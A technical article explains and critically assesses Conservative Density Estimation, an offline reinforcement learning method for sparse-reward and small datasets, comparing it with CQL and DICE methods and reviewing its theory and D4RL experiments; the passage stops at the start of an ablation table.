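# Conservative density estimation: the CMU Safe AI Lab's method for offline reinforcement learning from sparse data

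## The problem: learning from data that cover too little

Conservative density estimation (CDE) is an algorithm for offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to act from a fixed dataset of recorded experience, without further interaction with the environment. CDE is meant for datasets that carry little information because rewards are rare or recorded trajectories are few. It limits how often the learned policy may take actions that are not in the data. Zhepeng Cen, Zuxin Liu, Yihang Yao and Ding Zhao of Carnegie Mellon University and Zitong Wang and Henry Lam of Columbia University introduced it in *Learning from Sparse Offline Datasets via Conservative Density Estimation* (2024). Cen was a doctoral student in Carnegie Mellon's Safe AI Lab, advised by Zhao.

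The work first appeared at Frontiers4LCD, a workshop on learning, control and dynamical systems held at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Hawaii on 28 July 2023. The workshop's *Accepted Paper* page lists CDE among 100 papers accepted from 134 submissions. The team posted a preprint on 16 January 2024, revised it on 11 March, and presented the work as a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that year.

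The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a probability T(s′|s,a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s,a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted sum r(s₀,a₀) + γr(s₁,a₁) + γ²r(s₂,a₂) + …, and the goal is to find a policy that maximizes the expected return.

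In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries its current policy, observes the results and improves the policy. In the offline setting, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm has only a static set of transitions (s, a, r, s′), produced by a policy or mixture of policies called the behaviour policy. Their medical example shows the appeal of learning this way, because hospitals hold treatment histories and nobody would test a half-trained policy on patients. It also shows the difficulty. A policy that improves on the physicians must sometimes choose treatments they did not, and the records do not include the results of those choices.

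### Return as reward under a distribution

CDE rests on a second way of writing the return. The stationary distribution of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one, because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Now take the expected reward at step t, which is the sum over all pairs of Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s,a). Multiply it by γᵗ, add up the steps, and swap the order of the two sums:

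expected return = Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ,ₐ d(s,a) r(s,a).

So expected return is the average reward under d, up to a constant that is the same for every policy. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a policy always collects a single reward of 1 at step t = 2. Its return is 0.9² = 0.81. The rewarded pair has d = 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081, and dividing by 1 − γ = 0.1 recovers the return. An algorithm can therefore search for a good distribution over state-action pairs and then derive the policy from it. Most algorithms take a different approach, which causes problems offline.

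### How a value function goes wrong offline

The common approach is to learn a function Q(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. By the Bellman equation, Q(s,a) equals the reward r(s,a) plus γ times the expected Q(s′,a′) at the next step. Each training step computes the target r + γQ(s′,a′) from a recorded transition and moves a neural network's output for (s,a) towards it.

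The next state s′ comes from the dataset, but the learned policy chooses the action a′. If the behaviour policy never took a′ or a similar action in s′, then a′ is an out-of-distribution (OOD) action, and no training target has constrained the network's output there. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error and noted that it can be arbitrarily large without enough nearby data.

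The algorithm uses the highest estimated value, so errors in both directions do not cancel as they might if it averaged the estimates. Suppose a state has one recorded action with a true value of 5 and nine unrecorded actions with a true value of 4, and each of the nine estimates is independently off by +2 or −2 with equal chance. The probability that at least one of them is 6 is 511 in 512, and the policy will then choose an action with that estimate. The target for the preceding state-action pair will contain γ × 6 instead of the correct γ × 5. That pair may well be in the data, but its value is now wrong too, and the next round of updates passes the error to the pair before it. An online agent would try the overrated action, find that it is worth 4 and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot try it.

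Fujimoto and colleagues tested offline learning on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained DDPG, a standard algorithm that learns a Q-function and a policy together, on fixed data from three sources: a million steps of another agent's training with heavy exploration noise, the experience of an online agent learning at the same time, and a million transitions from an expert. In all three cases, the offline learner did significantly worse than the agent that gathered the data. On the expert data, it soon moved to actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. The simultaneous case is perhaps the most informative, because both learners used the same algorithm and the same data, but only the online agent could discover its mistakes by acting on them.

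Distribution shift also occurs after training. The updates above query unseen actions only at recorded states, but a deployed policy can reach states that no trajectory in the data visited. Levine and colleagues illustrate the problem with a result on imitation learning. If a policy errs with probability ε on states like those in the data, the best possible bound on its expected mistakes over H steps grows as εH², because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where it makes more. With correct labels for the states the policy reaches, the bound grows only as εH. For ε = 0.01 and H = 100, εH² is 100 and εH is 1. A bound of 100 is uninformative here, since a policy can't make more than 100 mistakes in 100 steps.

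Sparse rewards, which are zero except on success, make the training problem worse. Almost every target then consists only of γQ(s′,a′), so the reward for success reaches earlier states through a long chain of estimates. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 200 steps ahead adds about 0.13 to the value of the starting state. An extrapolation error of 0.2 on one unrecorded action near the start is enough to outweigh it. Cen and colleagues note in their conference slides that with sparse rewards it is hard to tell whether a policy is any good, especially by Bellman-style learning.

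Having few trajectories hurts more directly, because more of the actions a policy might consider lie far from any recorded one. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that, on Atari games with data from a single behaviour policy, methods that ignored extrapolation error did poorly, and attributed this to unstable value estimates where the data lack diversity. The two shortages also compound. If 5% of 1,000 trajectories reach the goal and a researcher keeps ten at random, there is about a 60% chance that none of the ten reaches it. The rewards would then all be zero, and no offline method could recover the goal from them.

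### Pessimism about values

One response is to keep the Q-function and bias it downwards where data are missing. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the best-known version, comes from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Its network minimises

½ (Bellman error)² + α × [average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the data's actions],

with both averages over recorded states. The bracket pushes down the values of actions the policy favours and holds up those of recorded actions. Kumar and colleagues proved that for large enough α the policy's estimated value at each recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The method also worked: it often reached two to five times the return of its predecessors.

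But CQL's formula still includes the Bellman error. CQL lowers the estimates for unseen actions, but information about a rare reward must still pass back through just as many value estimates, and approximation errors can build up at each step. Cen and colleagues argue that this is why value-based methods often fail on sparse-reward tasks, even with expert demonstrations.

The other weakness is α. The proof gives a threshold for α that scales with the largest possible reward, 1/(1 − γ), a constant for the noise in rewards and transitions, and one over the square root of the number of visits to a state. All else equal, cutting the data to a quarter doubles the α that the guarantee needs. Nobody knows the noise constant in a real task. For simplicity, the derivation assumes that every action has some probability in the data at every recorded state, an assumption that fails when data are scarce.

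According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), users either fix α, often between 1 and 10, or let it adapt to the gap between the values of OOD and recorded actions, aiming for a critic that is cautious but not "uselessly pessimistic". *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a higher α raises the value of recorded actions relative to the policy's own, so the policy favours them. That is sensible when the recorded behaviour was good, but if most recorded trajectories missed the goal, favouring their actions too strongly reproduces the misses. Cen and colleagues write that CQL's coefficient lacks a theoretical foundation for adjusting the degree of conservatism. This is a little harsh, since the threshold offers some theoretical guidance, but it only secures a lower bound on value and does not identify the α that gives the best policy.

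### Reweighting the data

Distribution correction estimation (DICE) starts from the other way of writing the return, as the average reward over the policy's state-action distribution d. Let dᴰ be the distribution of state-action pairs in the data, and define the importance ratio w(s,a) = d(s,a)/dᴰ(s,a). The average reward under the policy then equals the average of w × r over the data. Older importance sampling multiplied the ratios from every step of a trajectory, so a ratio of 2 at each of 20 steps gave a weight above a million. DICE needs only one ratio per state-action pair. *DualDICE* (2019) showed how to estimate these ratios from samples alone, without knowing the behaviour policy.

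DualDICE evaluates a policy that somebody has already chosen. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *OptiDICE*, used the same machinery to find one. OptiDICE searches for the distribution d that maximises

Σₛ,ₐ d(s,a) r(s,a) − α D(d ‖ dᴰ),

where D is an f-divergence, a measure of how far d departs from the data, and this α is the price of departing. The search admits only distributions that some policy could produce, which means that the share of time in each state must match what flows in from the starting distribution and from other states. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set out the solution. Each state receives a multiplier ν(s), which plays the part of a value, and the best ratio at a pair then follows by formula from r + γν(s′) − ν(s), averaged over next states. The policy finally imitates the recorded actions, each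 with weight w.

This approach never uses the value of an action outside the data, so it avoids the error described on the previous pages. But it depends on coverage. *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) states that DICE evaluation assumes the stored data sufficiently cover the state-action space.

A small example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the data and the policy visit some state equally often, so that the ratio there depends on the action probabilities alone. An action has probability 0.001 in the data and 0.5 under the policy. Its ratio is 0.5/0.001 = 500. Let this action pay 1 and all others 0, so that the policy's true average reward in the state is 0.5, and estimate that average by reweighting:

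| Recorded visits to the state | Times the action occurs | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 2 (the expected number) | 0.5 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 0 (about 82% of samples) | 0 |
| 200 | 1 | 2.5 |

The estimate is right on average, but with 200 visits it is usually zero and otherwise at least five times too high. If the behaviour policy never takes the action, the ratio is 0.5/0, which has no finite value. More data from the same behaviour policy will not help, because the sum will still omit an action that the policy being evaluated takes half the time in that state. This problem, called support mismatch, arises when a policy visits state-action pairs that have little or no probability under the data distribution. Fujimoto and colleagues had already warned that reweighting cannot correct a value estimate when the pairs a policy favours are missing from the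 dataset.

OptiDICE's final policy can still choose actions outside the data. The distribution it solves for has the form w × dᴰ, so it puts no weight where dᴰ is zero. But the policy is typically a neural network over continuous actions, and it gives some probability to actions between and beyond the recorded ones, where neither the imitation step nor the divergence penalty has samples to discourage it. Cen and colleagues argue that the penalty does little against errors on unseen state-action pairs because it acts only on the data's support. Kim and colleagues point out that the optimal ratio can be zero for every action in a recorded state, which leaves the policy untrained there. They also report that OptiDICE lags behind value-based methods in large, continuous tasks.

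Many theoretical guarantees for offline learning assume away support mismatch by requiring a finite concentrability coefficient, a constant C such that w(s,a) ≤ C for every pair. In the example, C is at least 500, and if the action is absent from the data, no such constant exists. CDE still searches over stationary distributions, but it applies CQL's pessimism about unseen actions to d itself. The method therefore bounds the ratio at those actions without having to assume that the data do so.

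## How the method limits time spent on unseen actions

CDE takes OptiDICE's optimisation problem and adds a limit on unseen actions. Cen and colleagues look for the stationary distribution d that maximises

Σₛ,ₐ d(s,a) r(s,a) − α D(d ‖ dᴰ)

subject to

Σₐ d(s,a) = (1 − γ) ρ₀(s) + γ Σₓ,ₐ d(x,a) T(s|x,a) for every state s,

d(s,a) ≤ ε μ(s,a) for every pair to which μ gives some probability.

The equation is OptiDICE's Bellman flow constraint, which requires that some policy could produce d. In it, ρ₀ is the starting distribution. CDE adds the inequality, where μ is a probability distribution over unseen (OOD) actions and ε is a small number. To draw a pair from μ, one takes a state from the data and picks an action uniformly from those that lie away from every action recorded there. Because the probabilities in μ sum to one, summing the inequality over all pairs shows that the policy may spend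 at most a share ε of its discounted time on unseen actions at recorded states.

The limit also applies to each state s, in proportion to how often s appears in the data, dᴰ(s). With ε = 0.03, the time spent on unseen actions in s can be at most 0.03 dᴰ(s). A policy that visits s as often as it appears in the data may therefore take unseen actions on up to 3% of those visits. If the policy visits s a tenth as often, it may take them on up to 30%.

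The method sets no such limit for states missing from the data. In principle μ could cover any unseen state-action pair, but in practice Cen and colleagues restrict it to unseen actions at recorded states, much as CQL does with its penalty. Suppose an unseen action leads to an unrecorded region that the policy never leaves. At γ = 0.99, the discounted time after a step is 99 times that of the step itself, so the policy could spend 0.5% of its time on such actions, well within a 3% limit, and 49.5% in unrecorded states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (2024) presents a later method that also addresses unseen states, by training the policy so that the next state follows a target distribution weighted towards high values.

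### The capped ratio

To avoid the infinite ratios that support mismatch causes, Cen and colleagues change the denominator. They mix the data distribution with μ,

d̂(s,a) = ζ dᴰ(s,a) + (1 − ζ) μ(s,a), with ζ = 0.9,

and define the importance ratio as w = d/d̂. At an unseen action the data term is zero, so d̂ = 0.1 μ, and the limit d ≤ εμ becomes w ≤ ε/0.1. They write ε̃ for ε/(1 − ζ) and set it to 0.3 for all tasks, which gives ε = 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The ideal solution therefore spends at most 3% of its discounted time on unseen actions.

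The mixture makes the ratio finite, but it cannot supply the rewards missing from the data, so the limit is still necessary. The divergence penalty now also measures the distance from d̂, and it is smallest when w = 1 everywhere. A policy with those ratios would spend 10% of its time on unseen actions, so the new penalty on its own would encourage some of the behaviour that CDE is meant to prevent.

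To solve the problem, Cen and colleagues put a price on each constraint. For the flow constraint, the price is OptiDICE's multiplier ν(s). The advantage A(s,a) is r(s,a) + γν(s′) − ν(s), averaged over next states, and measures how much better an action is than the state's value. Each unseen pair also has a price λ(s,a) ≥ 0 for the new limit. With the prices fixed, a pair contributes w(A − λ) − αf(w) to the objective, where f is the convex function that defines the divergence. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

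w = (f′)⁻¹((A − λ)/α).

λ is zero for recorded pairs. For an unseen pair, the best λ is just large enough to bring w down to ε̃, or zero if w is already lower. This is the same as capping the advantage of unseen actions at αf′(ε̃).

The method uses the "soft chi-square" function for f, which Lee and colleagues adopted for OptiDICE. It equals x ln x − x + 1 for x between 0 and 1, and ½(x − 1)² above that. The inverse of its derivative is eʸ for negative y and 1 + y otherwise. The exponential part keeps the ratio above zero, so even poor actions produce a gradient. The linear part prevents large advantages from producing the huge ratios an exponential would give.

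Take α = 0.001, the setting for the maze tasks. Since f′(0.3) = ln 0.3 ≈ −1.2, the cap for unseen actions is −0.0012.

| Advantage before the cap | Ratio if recorded | Ratio if unseen |
|---|---|---|
| +0.002 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| −0.001 | 0.37 | 0.3 |
| −0.003 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The cap is negative because ε̃ is below 1, so CDE treats an unseen action as slightly worse than the value of the state, however high the action's estimate. The table omits the normaliser, a single number that the implementation subtracts from all advantages and adjusts during training until the average ratio is 1. Without it, approximation errors could leave d with a total above or below 1.

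### From ratios to a policy

Training runs on batches of 512 recorded transitions. In the value step, a network for ν minimises

(1 − γ) × average ν at starting states + average of [wA − αf(w)] over the data,

with w given by the formula above. This is OptiDICE's objective, and it uses only recorded transitions. Its derivative with respect to ν(s) is the time that starts in s, plus γ times the reweighted inflow, minus the reweighted time spent there. At the minimum this is zero, so the reweighted data satisfy the flow constraint. The formula also shows why the recorded starting states have to match those at deployment.

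The objective is convex in the values ν(s), but not in the weights of a neural network. Information about a rare reward still has to pass from state to state through the difference between γν(s′) and ν(s), but overestimates of unseen actions cannot distort the values along the way. One bias remains because each transition supplies only one next state. Lee and colleagues proved that the objective computed from these single next states is exact in deterministic environments and otherwise an upper bound on the true objective.

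The value network gives an advantage only for recorded transitions, because the calculation needs the reward and the next state. Cen and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate the advantage of any action. They fit it to the advantages of recorded state-action pairs by squared error. They also draw five unseen actions for each recorded state and add to the loss the square of any amount by which the network's output exceeds the cap. The recorded pairs have weight 0.9 and the unseen ones 0.1. Outputs below the cap incur no penalty, so the penalty pushes estimates down only to a known level, which CQL's penalty does not specify.

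This regression is the main practical difference from OptiDICE. Lee and colleagues also train an advantage network, but only on recorded state-action pairs, so its output for other actions is extrapolated.

The regression needs a rule for which actions count as unseen. Continuous datasets usually contain only one action per state, so they do not show how widely the behaviour policy varied. Cen and colleagues train a copy of the behaviour policy by imitation (behavioural cloning) and use its standard deviation at each state as the width Δa of the "seen" region. An action is unseen if any of its coordinates differs from the recorded action's by Δa or more.

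This definition is strict. If the behaviour policy is Gaussian with independent coordinates, a second action drawn from it in the same state has a 48% chance of counting as unseen with one action dimension, 73% with two and 98% with six. So the limit restricts many actions that the behaviour policy could easily have taken, as well as those it would never take.

The last step turns the ratios into a policy π. Cen and colleagues minimise the KL divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between the policy's stationary distribution and the optimal one. At each state, this means minimising the average of

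−ln w(s,a) + ln π(a|s) − ln π̂(a|s)

over actions drawn from π. Here π̂ is a mixed behaviour policy, 90% the cloned policy and 10% uniform over unseen actions. If the network could represent any distribution, the solution would be proportional to w × π̂. For a state where every recorded action has a ratio of 3 and every unseen one a ratio of 0.3, the weights are 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the policy would choose unseen actions about 1% of the time.

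To simplify computation, the code approximates ln π̂ as 0.9 times the logarithm of the cloned policy's density plus 0.1 times the logarithm of the uniform density. If one treats the uniform density as a constant, this approximation penalizes actions far from the data more heavily, because the penalty keeps growing as the cloned policy's density falls. The approximation also makes CDE depend on a model of the behaviour policy, even though its value step does not need one.

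Lee and colleagues used a similar KL objective to extract the policy in their OptiDICE experiments. They reported that imitating the recorded actions with weights w did not work well, because few samples remain when the optimal policy departs far from the data. They trained the policy on all recorded states to make it robust in deployment. Cen and colleagues instead use only states from trajectories with a positive return, weighted equally, to approximate the states that an optimal policy would visit. With sparse rewards, this excludes every failed attempt. The policy can then specialise in the routes that worked, but it gets no training on what to do if a mistake takes it off those routes, even if the data include the state it reaches.

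Policy training begins after 20,000 steps on the maze tasks and 40,000 on the others, when the values have almost converged. Updating the policy and the values together from the start would let errors in one affect the other.

The 3% limit applies to the ideal distribution w × d̂, not to the resulting policy. The policy draws its actions from a Gaussian squeezed into the permitted range, which gives some probability to every action. In one action dimension, ignoring the squeezing, a Gaussian centred exactly on the recorded action would need a standard deviation at most 46% of the cloned policy's for 97% of actions to fall in the seen region. The KL objective discourages unseen actions but enforces no such limit.

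### What the bounds guarantee

The cap directly implies that the ideal ratio is at most ε̃ at every unseen action covered by μ (Proposition 3 of the paper). Cen and colleagues say this bounds the concentrability coefficient without the usual assumption that it is finite.

That description overstates the result. The proposition establishes that unseen actions carry at most 3% of the total weight in the ideal solution, but it puts no limit on the ratio for recorded pairs. At α = 0.001, for example, a recorded action with an advantage of 0.1 has a ratio of 101. The usual coefficient also compares the policy with the data alone, so an unseen action still has an infinite ratio by that measure.

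A trained network only approximates that solution, so Theorem 1 bounds the ratio that the network gives. It assumes that the network's advantage changes by at most L per unit of distance between actions. Let the actions have k dimensions and a range of M, let N be the number of unseen actions sampled at each state, and let ξ be the largest amount by which the network exceeds the cap at a sampled action. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

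w ≤ (f′)⁻¹( f′(ε̃) + ξ/α + (L/α) × [Δaᵏ + (Mᵏ/N) ln(1/δ)]^(1/k) ).

The proof compares an unseen action with the nearest sampled one. At the sampled action, the advantage is at most the cap plus ξ. At the unseen action, it is higher by at most L times the distance between the two, and the expression in square brackets bounds this distance. Cen and colleagues print f′(ε) in the theorem but f′(ε̃) in the proof. The f′(ε) must be a slip, because it would limit the ratio to 0.03 as the error terms shrink, although the exact solution may reach 0.3.

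The theorem divides every error by α, so it is sensitive to that setting. With infinitely many samples and no regression error, the distance term shrinks to Δa, not to zero. The example assumes that L × Δa = 0.01, an illustrative value, because the paper reports no estimate of L. The last column multiplies the ratio by 0.1, the weight of μ in the mixture.

| α | Tasks with this setting | Bound on the ratio | Time allowed on unseen actions |
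|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Mazes | 9.8 | 98% |
| 0.01 | Robot hand | 0.82 | 8.2% |
| 0.1 | Walking and running robots | 0.33 | 3.3% |

The bound is close to the intended 0.3 at α = 0.1, but at α = 0.001 it allows the policy to spend nearly all its time on unseen actions, so it offers almost no assurance for the maze tasks. A much smoother network, with L × Δa = 0.001, would lower the bound at α = 0.001 to about 0.82.

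Real training is also less favourable than this. With five samples, two action dimensions, M = 2, a small Δa and δ = 0.05, the bracket allows a distance of about 1.5, most of the action range, although drawing fresh samples at every training step increases the effective N. The error ξ may be harder to control, because it is the largest excess at any sampled action, whereas training minimises an average. The proof also deals with one action at a time, so the stated probability applies to each action separately, not to all of them at once. The trained network may still stay within the limit even though the bound is loose.

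### Learning a ratio or modelling the data

Like *DualDICE*, CDE learns a ratio between two distributions directly from samples. Despite its name, it does not estimate the density of the data over states and actions.

Other methods do model a density and use it to decide which actions are safe. *Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called CPED. It trains a normalising flow, a network that turns random noise into actions through invertible steps, so one can calculate the probability density of any action. A second network learns to tell generated actions from recorded ones, and its feedback improves the flow. CPED then confines the policy to actions whose estimated density is above a threshold, and learns a Q-function by ordinary Bellman updates. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained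 Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the general idea a support constraint, meaning that the policy may choose any action the behaviour policy could have taken, however rarely. *CDSA* (2024) uses the data's density after the policy is trained, adjusting its actions to keep it in regions the data covers well.

If an action is missing from the dataset but lies where the behaviour policy often acts, CPED accepts it, while CDE counts it as unseen once it is Δa away from the recorded action. Zhang and colleagues argue that the best action may well be of this kind, and that methods which stay close to recorded points will miss it. This objection partly applies to CDE because its definition of "seen" is so strict, but CDE only limits the use of such actions rather than excluding them.

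CPED relies on its density model, which is hard to fit when data are scarce. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the model's error that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so cutting a dataset to 1% of its size makes the bound about ten times as large. CDE needs only a rough width from its cloned policy at the regression step, but the extraction step also uses that policy's density.

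CPED also keeps the chain of Bellman updates that Cen and colleagues blame for failures with sparse rewards. It still did well on AntMaze, a set of six tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. Its scores totaled 377, compared with 218 for CQL. Bellman updates can evidently work in goal-reaching tasks when the policy stays where the data are dense, so direct comparisons are needed to justify CDE's different objective.

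## What the experiments found

Cen and colleagues tested CDE mainly on 17 datasets from D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets released in 2020. Three come from Maze2D, where a point mass must reach a goal in a maze and collects reward while it stays there. Eight come from Adroit, where a simulated robot hand spins a pen, hammers a nail, opens a door or moves a ball. Four of these contain expert data, and the other four contain only 25 human demonstrations each. The last six record three robots (halfcheetah, walker2d and hopper) in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The "medium" datasets come from a mediocre policy, and the "medium-expert" datasets add data from an expert.

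Cen and colleagues treated the Maze2D and Adroit rewards as sparse already. The MuJoCo tasks give a reward at every step, so the researchers replaced it with a binary reward. Trajectories in the top quarter of the dataset by total return received 1, and all others received 0. In testing, a policy succeeds if its return passes the same threshold. The recorded behaviour therefore succeeds 25% of the time, so successes in these datasets are not rare. That 25% is also a useful reference point for the success rates below. The new reward depends on the whole trajectory, although every method in the comparison assumes a reward r(s,a) that depends only on the current state and action.

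For Maze2D and Adroit, the results are normalised scores. *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization* (2026) sets out the usual formula:

100 × (policy's return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return).

Maze2D scores can go well above 100 because a policy that reaches the goal sooner than the reference expert and stays there collects more reward.

The experiments compared the method with seven baselines. Three were behavioural cloning (BC), CQL and OptiDICE. The other four were BCQ, which restricts the policy to actions that resemble recorded ones; IQL, which learns values without querying unseen actions; TD3+BC, which adds a cloning term to a standard online algorithm; and AlgaeDICE, another DICE method.

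Cen and colleagues copied baseline scores from the original papers where they could and ran the other tests themselves. Copying scores carries some risk. The corl-team, which maintains a library of offline algorithms, warns that papers do not always make clear whether they report final or best scores, and that the two differ substantially. For CDE, Cen and colleagues averaged the last five evaluations over five training runs with different random seeds. They used one value of α for each group of tasks, whereas Lee and colleagues had tuned OptiDICE separately for every task.

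### Sparse rewards

The table shows nine of the 17 results, including three of the four tasks that CDE lost.

| Task | CDE | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 134.1 | 111.0 (OptiDICE) |
| maze2d-medium | 146.1 | 145.2 (OptiDICE) |
| maze2d-large | 210.0 | 155.7 (OptiDICE) |
| pen-human | 72.1 | 71.5 (IQL) |
| door-human | 7.7 | 9.9 (CQL) |
| pen-expert | 105.0 | 114.9 (BCQ) |
| walker2d-medium | 53.0% | 41.0% (BCQ) |
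| hopper-medium | 85.5% | 81.0% (OptiDICE) |
| halfcheetah-medium | 82.0% | 97.6% (CQL) |

Across all 17 tasks, CDE beat the best baseline by more than 1% on seven, came within 1% of it on six, and trailed it by more than 1% on four. One of the seven wins is relocate-human, where CDE scored 0.3 and the best baseline scored 0.2, so neither could do the task. One of the four losses is hammer-human, where CDE scored 1.9 and CQL scored 4.4.

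CDE's large leads are on two mazes and walker2d-medium. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over five seeds, its lead is about 3.4 standard errors on maze2d-large and about 1.6 on walker2d-medium. The maze2d-large result is therefore fairly secure, but the walker2d-medium result could easily be luck.

Cen and colleagues also tested CDE on three MuJoCo "medium-replay" datasets, which contain the experience of a policy still in training. CDE had the highest success rate on all three, between 90% and 95%, but this comparison omitted OptiDICE. On four more Adroit datasets, CDE's clearest advantage was on pen-cloned, where it scored 56.9 and BCQ scored 44.0.

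The baseline scores are uncertain, because another paper reports much higher ones for some of the same tasks. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, list a CQL score of 94.7 on maze2d-umaze, where Cen and colleagues list 5.7. CDE would still win on that task. On the robot hand tasks, Zhang, Cui and colleagues report 109.9 for plain cloning on pen-human and 14.5 on door-human, compared with 63.9 and 2.0 in the CDE paper. The evaluation protocols may differ, but if the higher scores are right, plain cloning beats CDE on both hand tasks without using rewards.

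### A fraction of the data

A second theorem in the CDE paper describes how the result should depend on the dataset. It bounds the gap between the learned policy's return and the optimal return by

2R/(1 − γ) × TV + e_N.

R is the largest reward, and TV is the total variation distance, from 0 to 1, between the states in the data and those an optimal policy visits. The error e_N shrinks at nearly the rate N^(−1/4) as the number of transitions N grows, so cutting a dataset to 1% of its size makes the error about three times as large. The first term does not shrink with more data of the same kind. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can fall short of the optimum by more than 100, and the first term alone exceeds 100 once TV is above 0.5. TV could well be that high when most trajectories in the data miss the goal, so the theorem guarantees little in the cases CDE is meant for.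 The theorem also assumes that the learned policy's states are at least as close to the optimal ones as the data's are.

Cen and colleagues drew random subsets of 1%, 3%, 10% and 30% of the trajectories in the Maze2D and binary-reward MuJoCo datasets. They published the results as curves, without a table of scores. In Maze2D, CDE had the highest score at every subset size. On MuJoCo, it beat most baselines, with the clearest advantage at 3% or less. On the medium-expert datasets, it was about level with OptiDICE and IQL for halfcheetah and hopper, and ahead of them for walker2d. It again did better with small subsets.

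OptiDICE scored close to CDE on many of the full datasets but dropped sharply on the small ones. Cen and colleagues attribute the drop to support mismatch. On pen-human, which has 25 demonstrations, OptiDICE scored 42.1 and CDE scored 72.1, which fits that explanation.

In their introduction, Cen and colleagues go further and write that prior methods fail at 1% of trajectories. Zhang, Cui and colleagues ran a related test on halfcheetah-medium with its original dense rewards, where 1% of the data is ten trajectories. IQL's score fell from 47.4 to 25.3 and cloning's from 42.5 to 25.5, but CQL's fell only from 49.1 to 40.9. With 10% of the data, all three scored nearly as well as with the full dataset. Training on 1% is therefore difficult, but at least one earlier method can still do fairly well when rewards are dense. Binary rewards make the test harder because ten random trajectories contain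 two or three successes on average, and there is about a 6% chance that they contain none.

Random subsets also represent only one kind of scarcity. In *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets with Low Stochasticity*, Wang, Forbes and colleagues (2026) point out that practitioners often record almost deterministic behaviour because of safety and cost, and found that existing algorithms can lose much of their performance on such data. The CDE tests do not cover this case, because a random subset of a D4RL dataset keeps the randomness of the original policy. CDE might do badly here, since the cloned policy would have a very small standard deviation and CDE would then count almost every action other than the recorded one as unseen.

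### Dense rewards, other tasks and cost

With the original MuJoCo rewards, CDE trailed the best of four baselines on five of six tasks, including hopper-medium (51.2 against IQL's 66.3) and halfcheetah-medium-expert (75.6 against TD3+BC's 90.7). It led only on hopper-medium-expert, with 108.6 against CQL's 102.0. Its average was 76.7, compared with 82.3 for CQL, 81.7 for TD3+BC and 80.0 for IQL. Cen and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance on D4RL in their abstract, which is broader than these results support. They acknowledge that CDE may not win with dense rewards and argue that the baselines depend on such rewards. In their conference slides, they claim only better performance with sparse rewards or scarce data, which is closer to what they found.

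The researchers also tested CDE on five goal-reaching tasks with simulated robots, using mixtures of expert and random data. Unlike CDE, the specialised baselines for these tasks relabel trajectories during training, treating a state the robot happened to reach as if it had been the goal.

| Task | CDE | Best specialised baseline |
|---|---|---|
| FetchReach | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| FetchPick | 27.7 | 19.7 |
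| FetchPush | 16.6 | 18.2 |
| FetchSlide | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| HandReach | 17.0 | 11.5 |

The results on FetchPick and HandReach are among the best evidence for CDE outside the maze tasks, because the competing methods were designed for tasks like these. Cen and colleagues suggest that CDE did badly on FetchSlide partly because it may fail to combine pieces of different trajectories.

CDE takes a moderate amount of time to train. Training for 200,000 steps on halfcheetah-medium-expert took about 90 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with about 30 for TD3+BC, 40 for IQL, 150 for CQL and 200 for BCQ. The comparison does not include OptiDICE, so it does not show how much time CDE's treatment of unseen actions adds.

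The most important omission from the experiments is AntMaze, D4RL's maze tasks for a four-legged robot. The robot can start anywhere in the data but always starts in the same corner in testing. Cen and colleagues excluded these tasks because CDE needs the starting states in the data and in testing to match, which they call its major limitation. If the starting state in deployment is known and the data cover it, the value objective could in principle use that state instead of the data's starting states, but they report no such test.

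AntMaze would have been a particularly relevant test. Kang and Kwon (2026) write in *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* that scores on many D4RL tasks have reached a ceiling, but that AntMaze still exposes weaknesses in learning from distant rewards.

### What produces the gains

The limit on unseen actions is one of several differences between CDE and OptiDICE. On the three mazes, Cen and colleagues varied ε̃, the largest ratio CDE allows at an unseen action. The table also shows the share of time each value permits on unseen actions in the ideal solution, and OptiDICE's scores for comparison.

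| ε̃ | Time allowed on unseen actions | umaze | medium | large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
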